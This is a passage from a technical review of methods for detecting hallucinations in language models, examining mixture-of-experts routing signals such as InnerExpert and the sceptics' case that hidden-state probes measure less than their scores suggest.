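They measured uncertainty in several ways. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the combined prediction, and mutual information is the epistemic part of the split above. Expert variance is the average squared distance between each expert's prediction and the combined one. For example, suppose the gate weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the two experts give "road" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The combined probability is then 0.8, and the expert variance is (0.1² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.085. Gate entropy is the counterpart of router entropy.

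On 1,421 scenes of a kind absent from training, the mixture's uncertainty was better calibrated than a plain average of the same two experts on every measure but one. Predictive entropy gave the most consistent results, mutual information was less reliable, and expert variance did worst. Gate entropy was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar scenes. So the two measures closest to the ensemble analogy, disagreement between experts and an evenly spread gate, did poorly on the test most like detecting missing knowledge.

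Expert disagreement was a better sign of uncertainty when the researchers corrupted familiar images with noise and blur. They used a score that rewards a model for being certain about patches it labels correctly and uncertain about patches it labels wrongly. With mutual information, the mixture scored 93% and the plain average of the two experts scored 78%. In the same experiment, the plain average was often better calibrated.

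The plain average is also a weak baseline, because the members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same data. In a second experiment, where up to ten experts all trained on the same city scenes, the ensembles were slightly better calibrated overall than the mixtures.

### How language-model experts differ from an ensemble

Each expert in the image study is a complete network that makes its own prediction. In a language model, an expert's output is only one of the vectors that a layer adds together, so the experts don't produce separate answers, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", that could be compared.

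Researchers instead compare the directions of the experts' vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose a layer needs to produce the vector (1, 1). One expert outputs (2, 0), another outputs (0, 2), and the router gives each a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is correct, although the cosine similarity is 0. In an ensemble, a similarity of 0 would mean that the members had nothing in common, but here each expert has supplied a different part of the total.

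It may be normal for the experts in a language model to produce dissimilar outputs, even when the model has the fact it needs. They are trained together to make their weighted sum useful, and two experts that always gave the same output would waste capacity. Members of an ensemble, by contrast, learn the same task separately, so they tend to disagree where the training data left the answer open.

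Router weights are also ambiguous. They set the proportions for mixing the experts' outputs, and two experts with equal weights may both be necessary or may be interchangeable. Neither case implies that the model lacks knowledge.

The signals could still be useful if they shift from their usual values when a model makes an error. For example, the similarity between experts in one layer might normally be 0.2 but drop to 0.1 on invented names. A classifier trained on examples could learn this pattern even if the ensemble analogy is wrong.

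### What InnerExpert measures

InnerExpert records six routing signals at every layer for each token of an answer. Router entropy is the entropy of the router's weights over all the experts in the layer, including those it does not select. If a layer has four experts with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the router entropy is 0.94. Equal weights would give 1.39, the highest possible value for four experts.

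Expert similarity is the detector's measure of expert agreement. It multiplies the cosine similarity of each pair of selected experts by both their weights and adds the results:

similarity = Σ_i Σ_j w_i × w_j × cos(output_i, output_j)

As printed in the paper, this sum includes each expert paired with itself, and those pairs always have a cosine similarity of 1. The score therefore partly measures how concentrated the router's weights are. If the layer selects all four experts in the example and their outputs have a cosine similarity of 0 with one another, the score is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. With equal weights it would be 0.25, although the experts' agreement is the same.

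Three more signals describe expert usage over the answer so far. InnerExpert adds up the weight that each expert has received and converts the totals to shares. It then summarizes the shares with two numbers:

- Gini impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares.
- The inverse Herfindahl index, or effective number of experts, is 1 divided by that sum.

If the weights in the example were shares of usage, the sum of squares would be 0.52, the Gini impurity 0.48 and the effective number of experts 1.9. With equal shares, the Gini impurity would be 0.75 and the effective number of experts 4.

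Expert usage usually becomes more spread out as an answer gets longer. If a layer selects eight experts per token, it has used only eight after the first token, and later tokens bring in others. Signals that measure this spread can therefore increase with length whether or not the answer is right.

The last routing signal, the expert hidden score, applies LLM-Check's hidden score to each expert's outputs and averages the results by router weight. InnerExpert also includes LLM-Check's hidden and attention scores for the model as a whole.

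The classifier receives 1,360 numbers per token from one of the two models tested and 4,470 from the other. Most of these (1,024 and 3,870) are the usage shares of individual experts, so the classifier may learn that particular experts tend to be active in wrong answers, which is different from measuring disagreement in an ensemble.

### How well the combined detector works

Fonseca and colleagues tested InnerExpert on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that selects 8 of 64 experts per layer, and on Google's Gemma 4 26B, which selects 8 of 128 plus one that always runs. Each model answered 2,318 questions about news events of 2024 and 2025 from RealTimeQA, a regularly updated question set, once with a reference passage and once without. A third model, GLM-5.1, then judged whether the reference evidence supported each answer and listed any unsupported words.

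The researchers used these labels to train classifiers that estimate the chance that a token is hallucinated. An answer's score is the highest score among its tokens. They tested the classifiers on RealTimeQA questions from January to June 2026 and on samples of 200 questions each from SQuAD, TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), NQ-Open (real search queries) and FreshQA (facts that change quickly).

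Of five types of classifier, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had the best average AUROC for whole answers. The table compares it with other methods, with generation time as a multiple of the time the model needs to write the same amount of text without a detector:

| Method | AUROC, OLMoE | AUROC, Gemma 4 | Time, OLMoE | Time, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert (XGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
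| HaluNet | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| LLM-Check hidden score | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.77 | 0.58 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

The most informative comparison is with HaluNet, a trained detector that uses token probabilities, entropy and hidden states but no routing signals. Its code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its published description. InnerExpert's average was 0.03 higher than HaluNet's on OLMoE and 0.01 higher on Gemma. HaluNet did better on SQuAD for both models and on RealTimeQA for OLMoE, and it increased generation time by only about a tenth.

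Even this small lead may not come from the routing signals, because the two detectors also differ in their classifiers and in how they process hidden states. A direct test would train the same classifier with and without routing signals. The paper reports results for each signal alone and for all of them together, but not for that comparison.

InnerExpert has a clearer advantage in locating errors within an answer, which HaluNet and the sampling methods cannot do. For single tokens, the XGBoost version had an AUROC of 0.74 on OLMoE and 0.75 on Gemma, compared with 0.64 and 0.55 for the best simple score. An editor could use InnerExpert's token scores, though imperfect, to find the doubtful name or date in a sentence.

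The XGBoost version of InnerExpert had the best ranking but made poor yes-or-no decisions. The researchers chose a cut-off score on the training data and measured F1, which is high only when a detector catches most hallucinations and raises few false alarms. On Gemma, the XGBoost version's F1 for whole answers was 0.55, compared with 0.82 for HaluNet. InnerExpert with a small neural network as its classifier reached 0.85, but its AUROC of 0.90 was no better than HaluNet's. A developer using the XGBoost version would have to set a new cut-off for each kind of question.

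Most of the extra time goes into collecting the outputs of individual experts, which standard software adds together and does not expose. The researchers had to modify each model's code to save them. They timed all the routing signals together, and generation took 2.5 times as long as normal on OLMoE and twice as long on Gemma. Router entropy alone should add much less time, since the model computes the router's weights anyway.

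### Single routing signals

The routing signals behave very differently in the two models when each is used alone:

| Signal | AUROC, OLMoE | AUROC, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Expert hidden score | 0.693 | 0.722 |
| Gini impurity of usage | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Expert entropy | 0.613 | 0.884 |

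Router entropy is the simplest test of the ensemble analogy. If the analogy holds, the router should spread its weight more evenly across experts when the model lacks knowledge. On OLMoE, router entropy predicts hallucination barely better than chance. On Gemma, hallucinated answers tended to have lower router entropy, the opposite of the expected pattern, and reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 0.673. Expert similarity also has an AUROC below 0.5 on one model and above 0.5 on the other, so a rule that works for Gemma would mislead on OLMoE.

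The strongest signals on Gemma measure how widely the model spreads weight across its experts over the course of an answer. The paper does not define "expert entropy", but it is presumably the entropy of the experts' usage shares. Answer length could explain much of this result. When asked what share of American adults had received the latest Covid-19 vaccine, Gemma answered "19%" if it had the evidence, but wrote a long explanation with a wrong figure if it did not. A measure that rises with length would separate the two answers without detecting any uncertainty. The paper does not compare answers of similar length.

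Small differences in the table may also come from how the researchers processed the signals. Gini impurity and the effective number of experts depend on the same sum of squares, so they rank tokens identically within a layer. Their AUROCs still differ by 0.09 on OLMoE, which must result from how the evaluation combined the values. For each signal, the paper reports the result from the best-performing method of combining tokens, which makes the single signals look somewhat better than they would in use.

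### Detecting an error or detecting the missing passage

The test design leaves another explanation for InnerExpert's high scores. Each model wrote half its training answers with a reference passage and half without, and the share of answers that the judge marked as hallucinated depended heavily on this:

| Model | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.2% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 13.3% | 85.4% |

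A rule could ignore what an answer contains, flagging every answer written without evidence and accepting all the others. On Gemma's training answers, it would catch 87% of the hallucinated ones and accept 86% of the supported ones. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two rates, or about 0.86. On OLMoE, the rates would be 60% and 99%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.80.

InnerExpert scored higher than this on its test questions, but a detector that can tell the two conditions apart could do so by ranking answers only moderately well within each condition. If one picks a hallucinated answer and a supported one at random from Gemma's training data, 74% of the time the hallucinated answer comes from the condition without evidence and the supported one from the condition with it. A detector that recognised the condition would rank all these pairs correctly, and could then reach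 0.91 overall with an AUROC of only about 0.71 on pairs from the same condition. For OLMoE, where the overall score is 0.88, the same calculation also gives about 0.71. The test sets have a different mix of answers, so these figures illustrate the size of the effect and do not estimate InnerExpert's true performance.

A classifier could easily learn to recognise whether the model had evidence, because the evidence affects every token of the answer through attention and the classifier receives the usage share of each expert. However, a model without evidence does lack knowledge about recent news, so a true signal of missing knowledge would also differ between the conditions. Separate AUROCs for answers with and without evidence would help distinguish these explanations, but Fonseca and colleagues do not report them.

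The problem probably extends to all five test sets. The main text describes answers with evidence only for RealTimeQA and SQuAD, but the table of datasets lists equal or nearly equal numbers with and without evidence for every set. According to an appendix, the researchers used the reference answer itself as evidence for TruthfulQA and NQ-Open. HaluNet learned from the same labels and could use the same shortcut, so the comparison between the two trained detectors is still reasonable, but the lead both have over untrained methods, such as semantic entropy, may be exaggerated.

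A developer already knows whether a system supplied a passage, but needs a detector to find the unsupported answers among those written with one. When OLMoE answered without evidence, the judge accepted only 6 of 2,318 answers, so a detector had almost no accepted answers to distinguish from the rest.

OLMoE's test results also depend on very few supported answers: the judge accepted only 19 of 400 on both TruthfulQA and NQ-Open. Each of these determines about 5% of the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top could change the result by more than InnerExpert's average lead over HaluNet.

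Perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to its own words, had an average AUROC of 0.172 on OLMoE. This is far from random, since reversing the sign gives 0.828. OLMoE therefore gave higher probability to the words in its hallucinated answers than to those in its supported answers. One possible reason is that, without evidence, it often wrote long, formulaic sentences beginning with the date. With the sign reversed, perplexity would score 0.95 on NQ-Open and 0.89 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.93 and 0.83 for InnerExpert. Knowing to reverse the sign would require labelled answers, and on Gemma it should not be reversed. Still, a signal that takes almost no computation separated OLMoE's answers about as well as InnerExpert on these two sets, which suggests that the labels follow style or length quite closely.

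The labels show whether the supplied evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. One question was who had won a film festival's Director of the Year award, and the evidence mentioned only the director of "Barbie". Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but the judge marked the answer as hallucinated because the evidence did not name her.

To check the judge, one person labelled 200 answers without seeing its decisions, and the labels matched on 86.5%. In 20 of the 27 mismatches, the judge had flagged an answer that the person accepted. Half the sample was answers that the judge and a simpler method had labelled differently, so the agreement rate may not hold for the full data.

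### Whether routers select the experts a token needs

Router entropy would be easier to interpret if the router's weights reflected how useful each expert is for the current token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* tested whether they do by changing only the router's choice of experts. The researchers took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to difficult mathematics problems. For each token, they compared the eight experts selected in the final layer with 32 random sets of eight, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They recorded the probability that the model gave to that token with each set.

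Most tokens were easy, with an average probability above 0.9 across the random sets, and the choice of experts made almost no difference to them. On the hardest 6.9% of tokens, where the average was 0.5 or less, the router's choice was the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a set picked at random. The router's choice gave the correct token an average probability of 0.40, and the best set gave it 0.61.

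The comparison with the best set is somewhat biased against the router, since the researchers identified that set after seeing the correct token. Among 33 attempts, a few will nearly always do better by luck. On the same tokens, the router's choice was among the ten best sets 37% of the time, slightly above the 30% expected by chance. But the probability it gave the correct token stayed close to the average of the random sets, so on hard tokens the router did little better than a random choice among its higher-scoring experts. OLMoE did better, and its router's choice ranked first on 6.4% of its hard tokens.

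The paper traces this weakness to training. The update to an expert's router score is a product of three factors:

1. whether the router selected the expert (1 or 0)
2. the expert's weight
3. how changing the expert's share of the mixture would affect the prediction error.

For an expert that the router did not select, the first factor is zero, so training gives no information about whether that expert would have helped. Load balancing, which spreads tokens across experts during training, does not provide this information either, because it depends only on how often the router uses each expert. Router entropy therefore includes scores for many experts that training may never have tested on that kind of token.

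Retraining only the final layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, slightly raised the share of competition problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B and another model solved within a given number of attempts. Some errors on hard tokens therefore came from the choice of experts. The study covers only correct solutions, mostly in mathematics, and does not test whether router entropy is higher on tokens with poorly chosen experts.

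Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, apply a similar idea to factual errors. They argue that routers favour experts that handle common patterns and give low weights to "dormant" experts that hold rare facts. To measure an expert's importance, they take tokens that the model found hard to predict and on which the router had selected that expert. They remove the expert, divide its weight among the others, and record how much the prediction gets worse. When the model is in use, each expert gets a bonus based on its average importance:

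selection score = router weight + 0.1 × importance

The method also moves some computation from layers that matter little for hard tokens to layers that matter more, so the total number of active experts stays about the same. Average scores on tests of factual accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5.5 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.9 for GPT-OSS-20B.

These gains are weak evidence that routers overlook experts with rare facts. Most of the large gain for DeepSeek-V2-Lite came from TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, which is closer to a test of recall, accuracy changed by +1.2, −0.4 and +3.7 points for the three models. The bonus is also the same for every input, so an expert that is important for chemistry questions gets it on questions about Australia. An expert with high average importance but a low weight on a particular token may not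 be needed for that token.

If the researchers are right about dormant experts, expert agreement can miss errors because it compares only the experts that the router selected. For example, those experts could produce similar outputs that lead to "Sydney" while an expert that would have favoured "Canberra" stays inactive. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot help when no expert stores the fact, and suggest combining it with retrieval then.

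### Bayesian routers

Another approach is to train the router to represent its own uncertainty. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis at Imperial College London, Li (2025) replaces the router's fixed scores with a probability distribution over possible scores. The model draws several samples from this distribution, each of which gives a set of weights, and averages the weights before it selects experts.

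Variation across samples separates two cases that have the same router entropy. Suppose a layer has two experts. If every sample gives both a weight of 0.5, the router consistently mixes them equally. If half the samples give weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9, the router is uncertain about which expert to use. The average weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so the router entropy is the same. The epistemic part of the entropy formula is zero in the first case and 0.37 in the second, because the samples vary only in the second.

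To show that ordinary routers are unreliable, Li added random noise to the hidden states in a small mixture-of-experts model from IBM and measured the overlap between the experts selected before and after. If the model selects eight experts each time and six are the same, the overlap is 6 out of 10 different experts, or 0.6. The overlap fell significantly even with noise described in the thesis as very small, and the last four layers were the most unstable.

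The noise may have been larger than it sounds. The noise added to each number in the hidden state had a standard deviation of 0.5% or 1% of the average length of the whole vector. Because every number gets its own noise, the 1% level adds up to about 32% of that length in a vector of 1,000 numbers. A router that changes some of its choices under that much noise is not necessarily fragile.

In the thesis, Li tests six Bayesian routers, which place the uncertainty in the router's parameters, its scores or its selection of experts. Li reports that the approach made routing more stable, improved calibration and helped the model distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. However, one version that learned how much randomness to use for each token tended to reduce it until the router was almost deterministic again, which made its uncertainty signal less reliable.

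All the tests used multiple-choice questions. To test whether uncertainty identifies unfamiliar questions, the thesis trained the model on elementary science and measured whether its uncertainty separated science questions from medical and legal ones. Detecting unfamiliar questions is a different task from detecting hallucinations, because a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly or get a familiar one wrong. The experiments do not establish whether a Bayesian router would show more uncertainty when a model writes "Sydney" than when it writes "Canberra".

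## The case that these signals show less than they seem to

Sceptics accept that detectors that read a model's internals often score well in tests, but they dispute what the scores mean. Some argue that hidden states show whether a model recalled something but reveal little about whether it is true. Others argue that popular benchmarks contain clues to the label, that the model's output already contains most of the same information, or that the signal fails on new tasks and is not specific to the model it comes from. Nearly all the evidence concerns hidden states, because few researchers have studied routing signals in language models.

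### Recalling a fact and recalling an association

A false answer can come from the same process as a correct one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the two names often appear together in its training text. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where Obama taught law. The researchers sort a model's answers into three types:

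- Factual associations are correct answers.
- Associated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend strongly on what the model associates with the subject, such as "Chicago" for Obama.
- Unassociated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend little on the subject. A model with no information about a person called Brenda Johnston might give her birthplace as Portland, which is a plausible guess for almost anyone.

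The researchers built 12,293 short prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. They then blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, the same formula used for disagreement between two models, to compare the normal and blocked predictions. If blocking Obama's name cut the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, with the remaining probability on one other city in both cases, the divergence would be 0.37. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

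When a model recalls a fact, its early layers gather information associated with the subject, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers use it to produce the next token. Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations, which are wrong answers that draw on this information, followed the same steps with about the same strength. By layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, the hidden states at the end of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, because each state carried information about its own subject. The similarity was about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, because little information about the subject had reached the end of the prompt and the states mostly reflected the prompts' shared wording.

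Detectors had the difficulty one would expect from this. The table gives the AUROC for telling each type of hallucination from correct answers:

| Signal | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
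| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

An ordinary test would hide this difference, because 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated. Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. People who ask mainly about well-known subjects would therefore see more of the errors that probes miss.

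Training the model to refuse ran into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B to decline prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, about as often as it declined prompts it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

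This result follows partly from the definitions, since the researchers separated the two types of error by attention to the subject and then found that it differed between them. They acknowledge this and report that the same pattern appeared when they altered the hidden states directly. The probes on associated hallucinations also did better than chance and better than token probability, so the hidden states held some information that the output did not.

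A better-placed probe might find more. Cheang and colleagues probed the last token's state in the model's final layer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that middle to later layers usually work best, and that the most informative position is the token that holds the answer, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra, an inland city". On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe scored 0.71 on the last token of the response and 0.85 on the answer token. They could also predict from hidden states what type of error a model would make, such as whether it would repeat one wrong answer consistently or give it only occasionally.

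The best reply to the sceptics is that a model's hidden states sometimes identify the right answer even when the model keeps generating a wrong one, as Orgad and colleagues report. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measured this more precisely, using only trials in which a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes an error detector with two probes, one that reads the answer the model is about to give and one that reads the true answer. A mismatch between them predicts an error.

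These results cover errors in which the model had the right information but failed to use it. An arithmetic question contains everything needed to work out the answer, but nobody can work out a birthplace from a name. If a model has learned only to associate Obama with Chicago, no probe can recover Honolulu from its hidden states.

### Prewritten answers and leaked labels

Many tests of internal signals use teacher forcing, which means feeding a model text that someone else wrote and recording its hidden states as if it had written the text itself. This is convenient because the answers already have labels and the model needs only one pass. But the hidden states then reflect how the model reads an answer it might never have given, and the prompt may contain clues to the label.

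Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that such clues explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 detection methods on six question-and-answer datasets, with Llama-3.3-70B as the main model. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a collection of legal questions), the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. If the prompt contains "Correct: Canberra" and "Hallucination: Sydney", a classifier that reads the model's hidden states can learn to match the answer to these labels. It would do so equally well if the model's training data had never mentioned Australia.

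To measure the leak, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that uses no language model. It counts the words in two answers, gives rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the results. Comparing a hallucinated answer with the reference this way gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The control needs the reference answer, which detectors don't have in normal use, so a high score is evidence of a leak only where the tested model could also access the reference.

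The most direct evidence comes from DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, which uses changes in hidden states between four of the upper layers. On HaluEval it scored 0.96 with prewritten answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. According to the paper, teacher forcing inflates scores by up to 0.43, but no pair of its reported results shows a drop that large. The only gap of 0.43 in its tables is between a combination of four detectors and the best single one, both tested on the prewritten answers in MedHallu. DRIFT's drop of 0.34 is therefore the better-supported figure.

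Researchers can avoid the leak by taking only the questions from these sets and labelling the model's own answers, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu did when they reran DRIFT on HaluEval. The leak depends on how a test is run, so a high score on TruthfulQA or HaluEval is not suspect in itself.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the other two sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as live, meaning that the answers come from free generation and receive their labels afterwards. Most of the earlier methods did poorly on both. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B on these sets and on TruthfulQA, where the leak was weakest:

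| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Activation variance, ten samples | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| INSIDE | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between samples) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Word-similarity control | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The paper's own results provide the main reply to its argument. SAPLMA and DRIFT, which both learn from labelled examples, each averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across twelve models from six families, although SAPLMA is older and reads only one token at one layer. Trained probes also led in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The evidence from TruthfulQA is weaker, because DRIFT beat the word-similarity control by only 0.04, less than the paper's required margin of 0.05.

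RAGTruth, which tests whether a source supports an answer, is the harder case. The paper states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but its table lists activation variance at 0.78 and another method, PRISM, at 0.39. If 0.78 is correct, one method works on RAGTruth and the paper's conclusion is wrong. Otherwise, readers have reason to doubt other entries too, such as DRIFT's score on MedHallu, which is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

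The score of 0.27 for activation variance on TruthfulQA is also hard to interpret. The method measures how much the hidden states of ten sampled answers differ. The researchers say the score arises because models repeat common misconceptions confidently, so wrong answers vary less than right ones. This is plausible and fits what Cheang and colleagues found about associations. But the method trains a classifier on the variances, and the classifier should have learned from the labels whether high or low variance meant an error.

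The live sets may also contain answers that the tested model did not write. RAGTruth's human labels describe responses from earlier models such as Mistral-7B, so Llama-3.3-70B presumably read those responses instead of writing its own. HaluBench has the same 250 good and 250 bad answers for every model tested, which suggests that the models read existing answers there too. If so, the results show how well a probe can judge another model's text, which is useful but different from detecting the tested model's own errors. The poor scores on RAGTruth would then not show how well a probe would do on answers that the tested model wrote itself.

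### What hidden states add to the output

A probe that detects errors may still catch none that other signals miss. Suppose signals from the model's output catch nine of ten wrong answers, and a probe catches eight of the same nine, so adding the probe catches no more errors. Most studies report a probe's own score or compare it with one simple signal, such as perplexity, so they cannot show how much the probe adds to the other signals.

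Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the addition directly for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used two tasks from computer security. In identifier recall, the model gets the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to supply its identifier from a public catalogue. A response counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that does not exist. The other task is a set of multiple-choice questions. For each task, the researchers:

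1. trained five classifiers to predict errors, each from one kind of output-side information: the answer itself, its form and length, its text, the prompt, and a group of generation signals that includes token probabilities and agreement between samples
2. trained another classifier to combine the five scores into one, which served as the baseline
3. trained a probe on hidden states from a layer about 70% of the way through the model
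4. gave the probe's score to the combining classifier as a sixth input, and measured how much the AUROC rose on the same test questions.

The results were:

| Model and task | Output side | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
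| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The probes did best on identifiers, but they added least there because the output-side baseline was already close to perfect. Li and colleagues then improved the Qwen probe by having the model read a separate statement about whether each identifier existed. This raised the probe's AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline grew only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

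For multiple choice, the baseline at first included only the text of the model's chosen option. This left out little of Qwen's output, since Qwen usually answered with a single letter, but Llama wrote explanations with a median length of 886 characters. When the researchers added the full response, Llama's baseline rose to 0.7689 and the gain from hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Part of the original gain therefore came from information that was already in the text of the explanations.

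A weak baseline can make a probe look far more valuable than it is. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, the baseline fell from 0.82 to 0.57. The gain from hidden states rose to 0.257, even though the combined detector became slightly worse.

The identifier task probably makes the output side look stronger than it would be elsewhere. A classifier that saw only the identifiers in a response had an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. Training and test questions could share identifiers, so a classifier could learn that a particular invented identifier was false and recognise it in the test questions. In the experiment with separate statements, about 94% of the test statements also appeared word for word in the training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how well the detectors would work on unfamiliar identifiers.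 The task also accepts a real identifier that belongs to a different weakness, so it tests only for invented identifiers.

Defenders of hidden states can also point out that the gains are less uneven than they look. On identifiers, hidden states closed about 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for both models. On multiple choice, they closed 16% for Qwen and, with the full response in the baseline, 17% for Llama. The probe alone also did better on multiple choice than all the output-side information combined, even though that information included agreement across several sampled responses. A developer with access to the model might reasonably choose the probe and skip the sampling.

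Hidden states may add more before the model has stated an answer, when there is less output to read. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on a looped model, which passes a text through the same layers several times. Of the 412 responses that had not reached an answer after 48 tokens, 45 turned out wrong. Simple surface features predicted these errors hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. A classifier that counted words in the prompt and the partial response had an AUROC of 0.641, and hidden states had 0.758.

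The advantage over word counts is uncertain because there were only 45 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.21. A language model trained to read the same text did better than the word counts, and the study concludes that hidden states do not beat every method that reads the visible text. But it found that hidden states still carried a signal when comparing two answers to the same question, which question difficulty cannot explain.

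### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A probe that works well on one kind of question can fail on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes for four models on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentences that test for gender bias. In their main comparison, which covers three of the datasets, probes on the answer token had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.95 when trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. The probes carried over to another dataset only if it required a similar skill, such as recalling facts. Otherwise they did no better than detectors that use the model's output scores, and sometimes did worse.

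The researchers conclude that models encode several internal markers of truth, each tied to a skill, rather than a single one. For instance, a probe trained on trivia might learn to detect how strongly a name brings up a stored fact. That would not help show whether a model has correctly classified a film review as positive, because the task doesn't require a stored fact.

An experiment in *PARALLAX* gives a starker example. After Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on other HaluBench questions, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. When they trained it on RAGTruth instead, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, which means it usually rated good answers as more suspicious than bad ones. A developer who used this probe on new material would have done better to reverse its ratings, but would have needed labelled examples to know that.

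Defenders can reply that a narrow probe is enough for the many systems that do only one job, such as answering questions about a company's products. Training one takes little labelled data. In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers. Developers could also train probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, since Kossen and colleagues found that such probes lost less performance on unfamiliar question sets. Neither reply helps a general assistant much, because its users can ask for anything and its developers cannot label examples of every task in advance.

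### Whether the signal is self-knowledge

Papers on internal signals often describe a model as knowing when it is wrong. *Looking Inward* (2024) proposes a stricter standard for such claims. If another model could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, the first model's conclusion is probably not introspective. By this standard, a probe that detects difficult questions would not reveal self-knowledge, because a second model could also recognise them as difficult.

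*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that earlier studies, including SAPLMA, partly overstate self-awareness because a probe can learn that certain types of question are usually answered wrongly, without using any information about the model. The paper also recommends predicting hallucinations before the model answers. Once a detector can see the answer, its task becomes closer to reading comprehension.

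Ji and colleagues had already found that a probe on Mistral-7B's hidden states predicted Llama2's errors almost as well as a probe on Llama2's own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined why. They define a model's privileged knowledge as information about whether its answer will be correct that is in its own hidden states but not in other models'. They used three models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and five datasets, three of factual questions and two of mathematics. For each model, they trained probes to predict its errors, one from its own hidden states and others from the hidden states of the other two models as they processed the same question.

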